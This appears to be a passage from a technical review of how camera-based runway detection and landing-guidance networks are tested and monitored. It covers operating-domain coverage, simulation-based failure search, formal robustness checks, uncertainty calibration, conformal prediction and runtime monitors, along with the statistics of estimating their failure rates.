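| At the boundary | Descent that drifts between 7.8 and 8.2 degrees | Accurate guidance, or a clean stop with a notice | Wrong guidance, or guidance that flickers on and off |
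| Outside | Sun below the horizon, or a closed runway | No guidance, with a notice | Any guidance that appears valid |

Pooling results from inside and outside the limits can hide serious failures. Suppose a team flies 20 approaches just inside the limits and 20 outside them. A system that never switches on fails all the inside tests and passes all the outside ones. A system that always gives guidance, correct inside the limits and wrong outside them, passes all the inside tests and fails all the outside ones. Both score 50%, so the pooled score doesn't distinguish a useless system from a dangerous one.

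On the evening flight in Florida, the system didn't engage at Melbourne after sunset, which is correct behaviour outside its operating domain. But this is weak evidence that it can decline to give guidance, because the detector found no runway. A better test would use a clearly visible runway that the system should refuse, such as a closed one. At Sebastian the system kept giving guidance as darkness fell, which Balduzzi and colleagues count in its favour. If the sun was already below five degrees, a strict test would count that guidance as a failure, however accurate it was.

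A system that declines too readily will also do so mostly near the boundary. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the valid images their input check wrongly rejected showed runways that were very far away, very close or hard to see. A test set with few such images would understate how often these rejections happen near the boundary. The near-boundary band in *LARD 2.0* helps with this when testing detectors, but it covers only position.

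### Cutting the operating domain into boxes

A count of filled boxes, like the one for Daedalean's position data, also shows whether tests reach the edges. If a team cuts each of m continuous parameters into n intervals, and adds categories such as weather with D₁, D₂ and so on possible values, the number of boxes is

nᵐ × D₁ × D₂ × …

The coverage ratio is the share of boxes with at least one image, about 700 of 1,000 in Daedalean's case. Most of the empty boxes are dangerous to fly in. The team could fill the empty boxes with synthetic images or remove them from the operating domain. Removing them is reasonable only if the system also declines to give an output there, since a gust or a pilot's mistake can still put an aircraft in such a position.

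Balduzzi and colleagues also looked for gaps in other conditions. Their images were concentrated at glide slope angles of 3.5 to 4.5 degrees. The images included too little bad weather, no desert surroundings and no runways wider than 50 metres. There were also gaps when the sun was more than 70 degrees above the horizon, but the researchers considered these harmless because the sun affects the camera in much the same way at 70 degrees as at 90.

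The table shows how much flying a team would need to fill the boxes as it adds conditions. Each approach holds its glide slope angle and lateral deviation steady while passing through all ten distance intervals, so it fills ten boxes. The numbers of weather and runway types are assumptions, and the flying time again allows nine minutes per approach.

| Conditions | Boxes | Approaches to fill every box once | Flying time |
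|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1,000 | 100 | 15 hours |
| Plus height and direction of the sun | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 hours |
| Plus four types of weather | 400,000 | 40,000 | 6,000 hours |
| Plus three types of runway | 1.2 million | 120,000 | 18,000 hours |

Even the last programme would provide little evidence about any particular combination of conditions. After one approach without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate for that combination is 95%. If all 120,000 approaches were completed without a failure, the same limit on the average failure rate over all combinations would be about one in 40,000. But that average gives an eight-degree descent into a low sun the same weight as a three-degree descent at noon.

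Software testers often save effort by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. With ten intervals per parameter, this takes at least 100 approaches, and not many more with a good design. It can expose a fault that occurs only when a steep descent coincides with a low sun, but it may miss one that also requires a wet runway.

### Designing a dataset from a written operating domain

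A written operating domain describes aircraft positions and weather, but a network receives only pixels. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), from Airbus, the French railway company SNCF and several research institutes, describe how they translated one into the other for the original LARD dataset. They begin with the approach cone and restate the operating domain several times, each time more narrowly.

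Cappi and colleagues restricted the system to runways with striped threshold markings and to images that show the whole runway. The aircraft also had to be inside the approach cone of only one runway, because a detector alone can't tell which of two parallel runways the pilot wants. Finally, they restricted the system to clear daylight, because Google Earth Studio couldn't produce bad weather or realistic night images. This choice of tool limited the conditions the system could cover, so they rightly included the limit in its description. They could lift it later, when they added Microsoft Flight Simulator as an image source.

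The next step turns each condition into a property of the image. Weather becomes a range of contrast and brightness, and distance becomes a range of sizes. An object of width W at distance d covers about

f × W / d

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. For a camera 4,096 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, f is about 3,550. A runway 30 metres wide then covers about 29 pixels at two nautical miles and 190 at 0.3. A dataset for Daedalean's distance limits would need both extremes, as well as everything between them.

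Cappi and colleagues also sort what appears in the image by how much it should matter:

- The runway's four-sided shape, its clear border and its main markings are essential.
- A control tower, taxiways or tyre marks may help, but the network must still work without them.
- The colour of the vegetation and the presence of mountains or water should make no difference.
- Cars or a central divider indicate that the object is a road.

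A team could turn this list into specific tests, for example by removing the tyre marks from an image, or changing the grass from green to brown, and checking that the output stays the same. The list also changes with distance, because the threshold stripes that distinguish a runway from a straight stretch of motorway are invisible from far away.

The finished dataset must come from suitable sources, be complete and representative, and have accurate labels. To check representativeness, Cappi and colleagues compared the training images with the test images, which they assumed reflect the operating domain. The two sets had similar distributions of runway position and size. In both, the runway rarely appeared large, which means few images came from the last part of the approach. In the real images, the runway was slightly too far down and to the right, apparently because of where people had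 mounted their cockpit cameras.

That comparison can reveal a careless split but not conditions missing from both sets, because the same software generated nearly all the images in both. Recorded tracks of real landings would be a better reference, and Cappi and colleagues suggest using them to define typical scenarios. They left the comparison between synthetic and real images to future work.

### Searching for failures in simulation

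A fixed grid of tests spends most of its effort on conditions that the system handles easily. An automated search uses each result to choose the next test. For a landing system, it works as follows:

1. The team chooses the parameters to vary, such as the starting position or the sun angle, and sets a range for each.
2. The simulator renders the camera's view from the aircraft's current position.
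3. The perception software estimates the pose, and the controller steers the simulated aircraft accordingly. The simulator then renders the view from the new position, and the loop repeats until the approach ends.
4. A program scores the approach by how close it came to breaking a requirement.
5. The search algorithm picks new parameter values that seem likely to give a worse score, and continues until it finds a failure or runs out of time.

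Step 3 is called a closed loop, because each error affects the next image. A recording can't reproduce this, since the aircraft in it flew the same path whatever the network's output. For a requirement to stay within a permitted deviation, the score in step 4 can be

the smallest value, over the whole approach, of (permitted deviation − actual deviation).

A negative score is a failure, and a small positive one tells the algorithm where to look next.

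In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues applied such a search at the University of Michigan. "Falsification" means looking for a case that breaks a stated requirement. They used X-Plane to simulate a light twin-engined aircraft landing on runway 06 at Ann Arbor. A neural network found the runway, and conventional software located its corners by matching the view against stored pictures of the same approach. The requirements limited the aircraft's forward, sideways and vertical speed, its sideways position and its height.

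Two real flights, an airliner landing in New York and a Cessna at Ann Arbor, broke these requirements' limit on forward speed. Shoouri and colleagues attribute this to noisy measurements and to limits that were only rough estimates. If ordinary landings break a requirement, an automated search will find many failures that don't matter.

They then gave the controller the true position and added errors to one quantity at a time. The search tool, Breach, found no failure with sideways errors of up to 6.5 metres or height errors of up to 16%. The vision system's average errors were much smaller, at 0.3 metres sideways and 0.7 metres in height. But Breach tried only five samples for each limit. If a fifth of the possible error patterns caused a failure, five random samples would include none of them about a third of the time.

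Shoouri and colleagues tested a system with vision in the loop, starting the simulated aircraft at 441 combinations of sideways and vertical offset, up to 10 metres each way. With true positions, the aircraft met the requirements from offsets of up to 6 metres on one side and 7 on the other, and up to 9 metres low and 8 high. With vision, those limits fell to 4 metres on one side and 6 on the other, and to 7 metres low and 6 high, which made the safe area about 40% smaller. In some failures, the aircraft swung so violently that the runway left the picture. Testing one small error at a time would not reveal such failures. The simulations had no wind and covered only the last 800 metres. They also used a runway for which the software had stored pictures, so they don't show how well the system would work on an unseen one.

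### Mapping safe and unsafe light

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) at the University of Illinois searched for the lighting in which a landing system is safe in *Refining Perception Contracts*. Their system used a neural network to find points on the runway and a geometric solver to compute the pose. Jia, one of the researchers, describes a similar framework for end-to-end simulation in a 2023 thesis, *A Framework for Testing and Verification of Vision-Based Automated Landing*.

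A perception contract maps each true position to a region that should contain the system's estimate. Li and colleagues fitted these regions to 40,000 simulated samples. Their software then computed every path the aircraft might take if the estimate could fall anywhere in the region. If some paths left the permitted corridor, the software narrowed the range of lighting or divided up the starting positions, and computed the paths again.

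The lighting tests varied the general brightness from 0.2 to 1.2 (1.0 was normal) and the angle of a spotlight representing the sun from −6 to 34 degrees. After twelve rounds, the software had removed much of the range below 0.6 and above 1.15. It also removed a region at nearly normal brightness with the sun between 14 and 23 degrees, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles but a general brightness of 0.4 to 0.6, the system was reliable because the sun made up for the dim surroundings. A team that tested sun angles at only one brightness could therefore have concluded that these angles were harmful or harmless, depending on the brightness it chose.

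All 30 random approaches in the remaining conditions stayed in the corridor, and eight of ten in the removed conditions left it. From another set of starting positions, the software found a combination of positions and lighting in which all 30 approaches failed. The method is good at finding unsafe conditions, but its safety guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The mathematical argument requires every estimate to fall inside its region, and only 92.4% of the samples did. Thirty approaches without a failure are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. The simulated aircraft flew at only 10 metres per second, less than a third of a light aircraft's usual approach speed, which gave the controller far more time to correct errors.

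### Formal checks of keypoint networks

Formal verification aims to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every image in a defined set, including images that nobody has rendered. Li and colleagues considered their full landing pipeline well beyond what verification tools could handle. Researchers have therefore concentrated on verifying single networks against small changes to an image.

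*VerifIoU* (2024) checks a runway detector on LARD images. It calculates how small the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes could become under a given change to the image. For a brightness change of 0.002, it could guarantee an overlap of only 0.34 on one image of a landing sequence. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, that change is about half a step in an 8-bit image. Combining the detector with an earlier check of a pose network reduced the certified brightness change to 0.0005. Clouds, dusk and glare change an image hundreds of times more.

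These small numbers may understate the changes the network can handle. The method calculates a set of outputs that is larger than the real one, so it can fail to prove robustness that the network has. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) checks each keypoint separately. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, instead set a joint limit on the errors of all keypoints, which proves less about each keypoint but more about all of them together.

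The effect of errors in the runway corners depends on how they combine. Suppose the threshold is 100 pixels wide in the image. If both its corners shift three pixels to the right, the width stays the same and the distance estimate hardly changes. If each corner moves three pixels outward, the width becomes 106 pixels and the runway seems about 6% closer. A separate limit for each corner has to be strict enough to exclude the harmful combination, so it also rejects the harmless one.

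Luo and Liu consider every possible blend of an image and several altered versions of it. They calculate a set that contains all the network's possible outputs for these blends, then use an optimisation program to search the set for an output that breaks the joint limit. If there is none, the network is certified for all the blends. If there is one, the result is "unknown", because the network might never produce that output. Their method certified many cases with strict limits in which separate checks failed, but their illustrated example is a parked aircraft, not a runway.

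Blends also model changing light poorly. A blend of a noon image and an evening image contains two faint sets of shadows, while a real afternoon image has one set, partway between the two. A certificate applies only to the neighbourhood of the chosen image, so it provides no evidence about a runway that looks different.

### Low sun, glare, dusk, night and wet runways

**Low sun.** When the sun is five degrees up, a hangar 20 metres high casts a shadow almost 230 metres long, which can create a false edge across the runway. A low sun behind the aircraft lights the markings, but a low sun ahead may shine into the camera lens. A team can calculate when a landing will face the sun. At 40 degrees north, the sun sets between compass bearings of about 239 and 301 degrees over the year, so a pilot landing due west faces the setting sun around the equinoxes, while one landing due north never does.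 The Florida flights provide no separate measurement of how landing into a low sun affects the error.

**Glare.** Light from the sun scatters inside the lens and adds a veil over the whole picture. If L₁ is the brightness of the paint, L₂ that of the asphalt and V that of the veil, the contrast is

(L₁ − L₂) / (L₁ + L₂ + 2V).

With L₁ = 4 and L₂ = 1, a veil of V = 5 lowers the contrast from 0.6 to 0.2. Where the light exceeds what the sensor can record, no software can recover the lost detail. The cluster of failures that Li and colleagues found is the clearest measurement of glare's effect, but it came from a simulated spotlight that overexposed the runway. With a real lens that has dust or scratches, failures might occur at other angles.

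**Dusk.** In low light, a camera needs more amplification, which makes noise more visible, or a longer exposure, which causes motion blur. If the light falls to a tenth, the ratio of signal to random noise falls by a factor of about three. In a turn of three degrees a second, the 4,096-pixel camera described above blurs the image by about one pixel at Daedalean's maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds. An exposure ten times longer would blur it by about nine pixels, almost a third of the width of a 30-metre runway at two nautical miles. The best real-world measurement of dusk's effect is the shrinking detection distance at Sebastian, though the slow computer may have contributed. Li and colleagues found a similar decline in simulation, but their brightness scale doesn't correspond to physical units, so the two thresholds can't be compared.

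**Night.** Painted edges disappear beyond the reach of the landing lights, and the runway becomes rows of bright points. A network trained by day has to recognise an almost entirely different object, so it is unsurprising that Paul and colleagues found very large night errors for their daytime networks and that Chigot and colleagues' daytime detector scored low at night. Missing the runway at night is the right result for a system approved only for daylight. It would be more useful to measure how often such a network reports a wrong runway with high confidence, which an average detection score doesn't isolate.

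**Wet runways.** A film of water turns the runway into a partial mirror. Smooth water reflects about 2% of the light that hits it from directly above, but about 70% of the light that hits it at three degrees to the surface, the angle at which an approaching camera sees the runway. The image then shows the sky or sun reflected over both paint and asphalt, and at night it may show a second set of runway lights. Published error rates for wet runways are hard to find. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis with fog and rain but left out the results for lack of space.

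Daedalean's operating domain doesn't require a dry runway, so a wet one in good visibility can be inside it. But the domain does require clearly visible markings and enough contrast, which reflections can remove. Unless the team decides before testing how much contrast is enough, it can excuse any failure on a wet runway by saying afterwards that the runway was outside the domain.

### From failures at the edges to a failure rate

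A search that works well will find many failures, so the share of its tests that fail says almost nothing about everyday landings. The team can correct for this by weighting each test, as in the earlier example of clear and hazy approaches. Let p(x) be how often condition x occurs in service, q(x) how often the team tested it, and f(x) equal 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. With n tests, the estimated failure rate is

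(1/n) × the sum of f(x) × p(x) / q(x).

This is importance sampling. If one kind of steep descent makes up 20% of the tests but only one in 10,000 real landings, each failure there counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. If the team rarely tests a common condition, a single failure there gets a large weight and can dominate the result.

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested a runway-detecting neural network on X-Plane images with glide slope angles from 1 to 7 degrees and distances from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. They counted a missed runway as a failure. After each round, they fitted a statistical model to predict where the detector would fail, then chose three new tests: one where the model was uncertain, one near the predicted border between success and failure, and one where failure seemed likely.

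The detector failed 571 of 999 tests, or 57%. Moss and colleagues used the fitted model to predict success or failure at 250,000 points and weighted each point by how often they expected it to occur in service, which gave an estimated failure rate of 0.58%. At that rate, ordinary sampling would have produced about six failures in 999 tests, too few to map where the detector is weak.

The lower figure depends on assumptions about how pilots fly. Moss and colleagues assumed that glide slope angles average 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Under that assumption, a detector that fails only above 4.5 degrees would fail on 0.13% of approaches. If the true standard deviation is 0.75 degrees, it would fail on 2.3%, or 17 times as many. Moss and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and recommend learning the distribution from recorded flights. They also suggest flying some of the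 safe test points to check the simulator.

Developers could obtain some of the other weights in the same way. Landing times and runway directions determine where the sun is relative to the aircraft, and weather records show roughly how often runways are wet. For worn paint or confusing surroundings, developers would first have to survey the runways the system is meant to serve.

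## Uncertainty estimates and runtime monitors

No list of conditions covers everything that can make a network fail, so developers also try to catch wrong outputs in flight. A runtime monitor is software that checks the camera image, the network's internal values or its output, and withholds the guidance if something looks wrong. If the monitor works, the pilot or autopilot briefly loses guidance instead of following a wrong path, so more frequent network errors are tolerable. The table of corrections in Christensen and colleagues' collision-avoidance system is the ideal case, because it catches every error of networks that answer correctly for at least 97% of the stored inputs. A camera-based network cannot have such a table, so its monitor has to recognise errors from indirect signs.

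### How good a monitor has to be

Let p be the probability that the network gives wrong guidance on an approach, and m the probability that the monitor misses it when that happens. Undetected wrong guidance then occurs on a share

p × m

of approaches. Durand and colleagues tolerate one wrong latitude in ten million approaches. If the network is wrong once in 1,000, the monitor may miss only one wrong output in 10,000.

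Developers can measure m only on approaches where the network fails. By the rule of three, the monitor must catch all of 30,000 wrong outputs to rule out a miss rate above one in 10,000. A network that fails once in 1,000 approaches needs 30 million approaches to produce that many wrong outputs. Testing the network and monitor together would take the same number. A monitor therefore reduces the flying needed for testing only if developers can produce failures more easily, for instance in a simulator, and if the monitor catches real failures as often as artificial ones.

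Tests also have to count false alarms, because a monitor that rejects every frame never misses an error. The monitor needs its own held-out data because most monitors have thresholds or other parameters that developers fit to example images. A good score on the runways in those images shows only that the monitor works there.

### Reported uncertainty and its calibration

The simplest monitor rejects any pose whose reported uncertainty is too large. This works only if the uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that it matches the real errors. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a network could output the same large uncertainty for every image and still be calibrated on average. Statisticians call how small the stated uncertainties are their sharpness.

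The network in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* learns to report a standard deviation σ along with its estimate μ of each corner coordinate. The usual way to train this is to minimise

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ,

where y is the true coordinate. The fraction penalises large errors with a small σ, and the logarithm penalises a needlessly large σ. The formula printed in the paper counts the logarithm twice. If the code does the same, it favours values of σ about 30% too small.

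The researchers trained on 10,093 LARD images and validated on 1,261 others. The version they examined for calibration had a mean error of 0.8 pixels and typically reported a σ of about one pixel. It was slightly overconfident, and they estimate that raising every σ by about 20% would correct this. Without that correction, if the errors are normally distributed, a stated 95% interval would contain only 90% of them. The discrepancy is much larger for rare errors, with those beyond five reported standard deviations about 50 times as common as the reported σ implies.

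The random split held out individual frames but not whole runways, so the result is weak evidence about performance on a new runway. On the runways Daedalean held out, only 27% of the threshold errors fell within the reported standard deviation, compared with the expected 68% or so, which would make typical errors about three times as large as stated.

Klushyn and colleagues worked with real images and a network that was already trained. They left its predictions unchanged, because changing them could require new validation or certification. Extra layers learn from the training errors to draw, around each corner, an ellipse that probably contains the true position. Errors tend to be smaller on training images than on new ones, so the team then rescaled the ellipses to fit the errors on a separate calibration set. They also gave small, distant runways more weight in training, because large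 ones would otherwise dominate.

On the test images, the ellipses contained the true corners about as often as they should, for both small and large runways. But the evaluation includes only runways that the network found and located roughly correctly, because a missed runway has no corner error to measure. The calibration results therefore exclude the worst failures. The uncertainty estimates for the aircraft's position were less accurate than those for the corners. Klushyn and colleagues attribute this to a linear approximation that becomes inaccurate at long range and to the assumption that the camera's own parameters are known exactly.

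Their work also gives a reason to distrust the normal distribution for large errors. The usual training objective for this type of network almost ignores errors beyond a certain size, so training does little to correct them. On COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs that they used to test estimates of people's body positions, switching to a distribution that allows more large errors cut one network's average coverage error from 0.060 to 0.002. They kept the normal distribution for landing because the navigation filter requires it and because it fitted the runway data much better than it fitted the photographs.

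The paper doesn't specify how the data were split, so the calibration may not hold on unseen runways. It did not hold in fog, an unseen condition. When the network failed on the approach to Charlotte, its estimated uncertainty did not consistently increase. A threshold on uncertainty would have accepted some of those frames, and the navigation filter would have given them too much weight.

### A consistency check from satellite navigation

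A satellite-navigation receiver usually picks up more satellites than it needs to calculate a position. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses the extra signals to check the rest. The receiver finds the position that best fits all the signals, then measures how far they disagree with it. The 2025 pose pipeline does this with runway corners. Four corners provide eight image coordinates, while the pose has six unknowns, so two coordinates' worth of information is left for checking:

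1. The network estimates the eight coordinates and a standard deviation for each.
2. A solver finds the pose that fits them best, giving less weight to uncertain coordinates.
3. The software calculates where the runway's known corners would appear from that pose.
4. It divides each remaining discrepancy by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.
5. If the sum exceeds a limit c, the system rejects the frame.

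If the errors are independent, normally distributed and correctly calibrated, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The probability of rejecting a sound frame is then

α = e^(−c/2),

so a limit of 9.2 gives a false alarm rate of 1%. (The algorithm printed in the paper has the final comparison the wrong way round, but the text describes it correctly.)

This rate is sensitive to poor calibration. If the true standard deviations are k times the reported ones, the rejection rate rises from α to α^(1/k²). A rate of 1% becomes 4% when the true values are 20% larger than reported, and 60% when they are three times as large. Rejecting 60% of frames is safer than giving wrong guidance, but a pilot would have little use for such a system.

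To test the check, the researchers copied a real error in which the network had placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. They added an error of the same size to every validation case, and the resulting sums were clearly separated from those of the unaltered cases. The check can therefore catch a gross geometric error, but the test used only one type of fault at one size, and again held out only frames. The paper doesn't establish how small an error the check can catch.

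Unlike Daedalean's outline display, the check could also expose some mistakes in the runway database. On a two-kilometre runway, a listed width that is 10% too large has the same effect on the fit as a far end misplaced by about 180 metres. The nine-centimetre width error that would shift Daedalean's distance estimate by ten metres is equivalent to a length error of only about six metres, which is probably too small to detect.

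Some dangerous errors produce no discrepancy. Six of the eight possible directions of error correspond to a change in pose, so if the errors are independent and equally large, about three-quarters of the total squared error changes the pose estimate and only a quarter shows up in the discrepancy. If the corner errors together match the view from another position, the solver returns that position and the discrepancy is zero. The paper acknowledges that detection becomes impossible when the errors are perfectly correlated. Haze that blurs the far end of a runway could easily move both far corners together.

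One remedy is to take roll, pitch and heading from the aircraft's inertial instruments, an option Klushyn and colleagues describe for calculating position. Only the three position coordinates are then unknown, so four corners leave five spare measurements instead of two. An error that looks like a different position at the same attitude could still pass, but many combinations of position and attitude errors that previously went unnoticed would be detected.

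### Conformal prediction with runways as cases

Conformal prediction adds a margin to a trained network's output, for instance by enlarging the detector's box so that it contains the whole runway with a chosen probability. It makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

For each of n calibration cases, developers calculate a score, which is the smallest margin that would have been enough. The next case will have a score too. Suppose that the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest, so each rank has a probability of 1/(n + 1). For a tolerated miss rate α, the developers calculate

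k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up,

and use the k-th smallest calibration score as the margin. The margin is too small only if the new score ranks above k. The probability of that is at most

(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If α is below 1/(n + 1), k becomes n + 1, but there are only n calibration scores. The next case's score will exceed the largest of them with probability 1/(n + 1), so no finite margin can guarantee a miss rate below that.

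To support a claim about the next runway, each runway, not each image, must count as one case. A runway's score is the largest margin required for any of its images. A miss means the margin is too small for at least one image of a new runway.

| Calibration runways | Lowest miss rate that the method can guarantee | Upper 95% limit for one particular calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
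| 14 | 6.7% | 19% |
| 79 | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| 130 | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The middle column is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. They will have only one, and it may happen to contain easy runways. The last column allows for this, using the same formula as earlier for a perfect record of n approaches.

A developer with 370 images from each of five runways could count them as 1,850 cases and apparently guarantee a miss rate of 0.05%. The guarantee would hold for new images from the same pool, but an image of a sixth runway isn't exchangeable with those images. Exchangeability also fails if the calibration images are all from clear days and the next approach is in fog.

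*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applied the method to two detectors with a tolerated miss rate of 30%, split equally among the four sides of the box at 7.5% each. The resulting margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side, and the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, above the 70% target. Before enlargement, very few boxes contained the whole runway, although they overlapped it well. A precision score that counts only boxes containing the whole runway rose from about 1% before enlargement to between 53% and 57% after it.

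The detectors had not trained on the test runways. But the researchers both set and checked the margins on LARD's test images, and the paper doesn't describe separating those images by runway. If they split the images at random, the measured coverage applies to more images of the same runways.

Dividing the tolerated miss rate among four sides also raises the method's limit fourfold, to 4/(n + 1). Scoring each box by its worst side would avoid this. The margins matter less for a system like Daedalean's, because its crop already extends a full box width beyond the detection on every side. A fixed margin also can't serve as an alarm, because it is the same for clear and bad images. To turn the method into a monitor, developers would have to let the margin vary with the image and reject frames where it became too wide.

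### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify images for which the network's measured error rate doesn't apply. Part of this needs no machine learning. Balduzzi and colleagues describe software that checks whether the aircraft is within the permitted volume, using a rough position from other sensors, and checks the image by measuring its brightness, contrast and sharpness. Their sample requirements include a brightness between 30 and 140 and a contrast between 25 and 95.

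They also built a detector from the four models in their second network. Each model estimates the runway's outline and the variance of its own errors. For any one of the six outputs, the combined variance is

average of the four reported variances + variance of the four estimates.

The added term is large when the models disagree, which may mean that the image is unlike anything they trained on. The detector scales the variances by their typical values in training and rejects the image if the combined score is too high. A hard but valid image, such as one of a distant runway, can also get a high score, so Balduzzi and colleagues suggest using the disagreement alone as an alternative.

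At the chosen threshold, the detector had a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.964. If rejections count as positives, as in Balduzzi and colleagues' explanation of the threshold, 98.6% of the rejected images were unsuitable and the detector accepted 3.6% of the unsuitable images. If acceptances count as positives, 1.4% of the accepted images were unsuitable and the detector rejected 3.6% of the suitable images.

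The developers apparently chose the threshold on the same data that produced these figures, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. This bias is small when there are enough independent images. About 18,400 unsuitable images would be enough to measure the detection rate to within one percentage point at every possible threshold at once, with 95% confidence. The earlier formula gives the same number for a single threshold fixed in advance. With a few hundred images, or with thousands of near-identical frames, picking the best threshold could overstate the detector's performance much more.

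The proportion of unsuitable images matters more than the threshold. If half the evaluation images were unsuitable and rejections count as positives, the detector rejected about 1.4% of the valid images. At that rate, if only one image in 1,000 is unsuitable in service, about 93% of rejections will be false alarms.

The most serious limitation is that the detector is mainly meant to catch failures that are relatively easy to recognise. Balduzzi and colleagues give an important example: crops that contain no runway, produced by false detections. Rejecting a field or a road is useful, but much easier than recognising that a real runway is unfamiliar enough to cause a large error. The precision and recall are therefore poor evidence of how the detector would perform on unseen runways. A better test would measure how often it rejects the worst pose estimates on runways used neither to train the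 network nor to set the threshold.

### Three monitors on unseen runways

Dario and colleagues did hold out runways. They trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic LARD images of 22 runways, used 1,458 images of five others for validation, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 more. They then added three monitors:

- One compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the operating domain.
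- Another measures brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and a statistic called entropy, and rejects images with values that were extreme or absent in training.
- The last compares values inside the network with those it produced for correct detections in training.

The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The researchers required a 70% overlap between the predicted and correct boxes, so some of these errors would be harmless in a system with a wide crop. The table shows their results, recalculated as shares of all images and of all errors.

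| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

The value of catching about half the errors depends on how many images the monitors rejected. Rejecting 40.8% of images at random would catch 40.8% of the errors on average. The check on image statistics did hardly better than chance, while the check on internal values caught almost twice as many errors as random rejection would. With all three, the remaining guidance was wrong nearly as often as before.

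Dario and colleagues count it as an error when the position check rejects an image from outside the operating domain that the network happens to get right. This is a little unfair, because the check is meant to reject such images and is correct to do so. They chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, and conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

The monitors complemented one another. Together, the three caught 48% of errors, close to the 51% expected if each had caught errors independently of the others. Adding other types of checks could therefore help, but each would also cause more false alarms.

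### Failures that network and monitor share

Combining checks helps much less if the same bad image makes both the network and the monitor fail, as happened in Dario and colleagues' second experiment. They altered the test images with artificial noise, blur, fog and brightness changes. The monitors had not been trained on these alterations, so the experiment held out conditions as well as runways.

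With the strongest noise, the network's error rate rose from 20% to 82%. The monitor that reads the network's internal values caught only 6% of those errors, compared with 20% of errors on clean images. It caught a smaller share because it depends on the same processing that the noise disrupted.

The check on image statistics runs before the network. It caught every error in the noisy images, but only because it rejected all of those images. Under one level of frosted blur, the network's error rate rose to 39%, but the check rejected only 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as without the blur, and missed 85% of the errors. A monitor that is independent of the network can still fail when the network does if the damage to the image doesn't affect what the monitor measures.

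Several of the other methods have the same weakness. RAIM uses standard deviations from the network it is checking. Daedalean's four models have the same design and differ only in their random starting values, so a type of runway missing from the training data is missing for all of them. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that developers need to justify why such models would not fail together. The formula p × m accounts for shared failures only if m is measured on the network's real failures. If m is measured on a separate collection of odd images, it may be much smaller.

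Monitors are still useful in an advisory system, where withholding some of the wrong guidance helps as long as the pilot can see to land. But for autonomous landing, the tolerated rate of undetected wrong guidance is 10,000 times lower, and a monitor that catches half the errors only halves the actual rate.

The best protection against a shared failure is information that doesn't come from the camera. Satellite navigation can provide it, but not when the vision system is in use because GPS has been lost. Inertial instruments and a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, still work then. Over level ground, an altimeter could reveal the height error caused by a wrong runway width, even when the runway outline fits the image perfectly.
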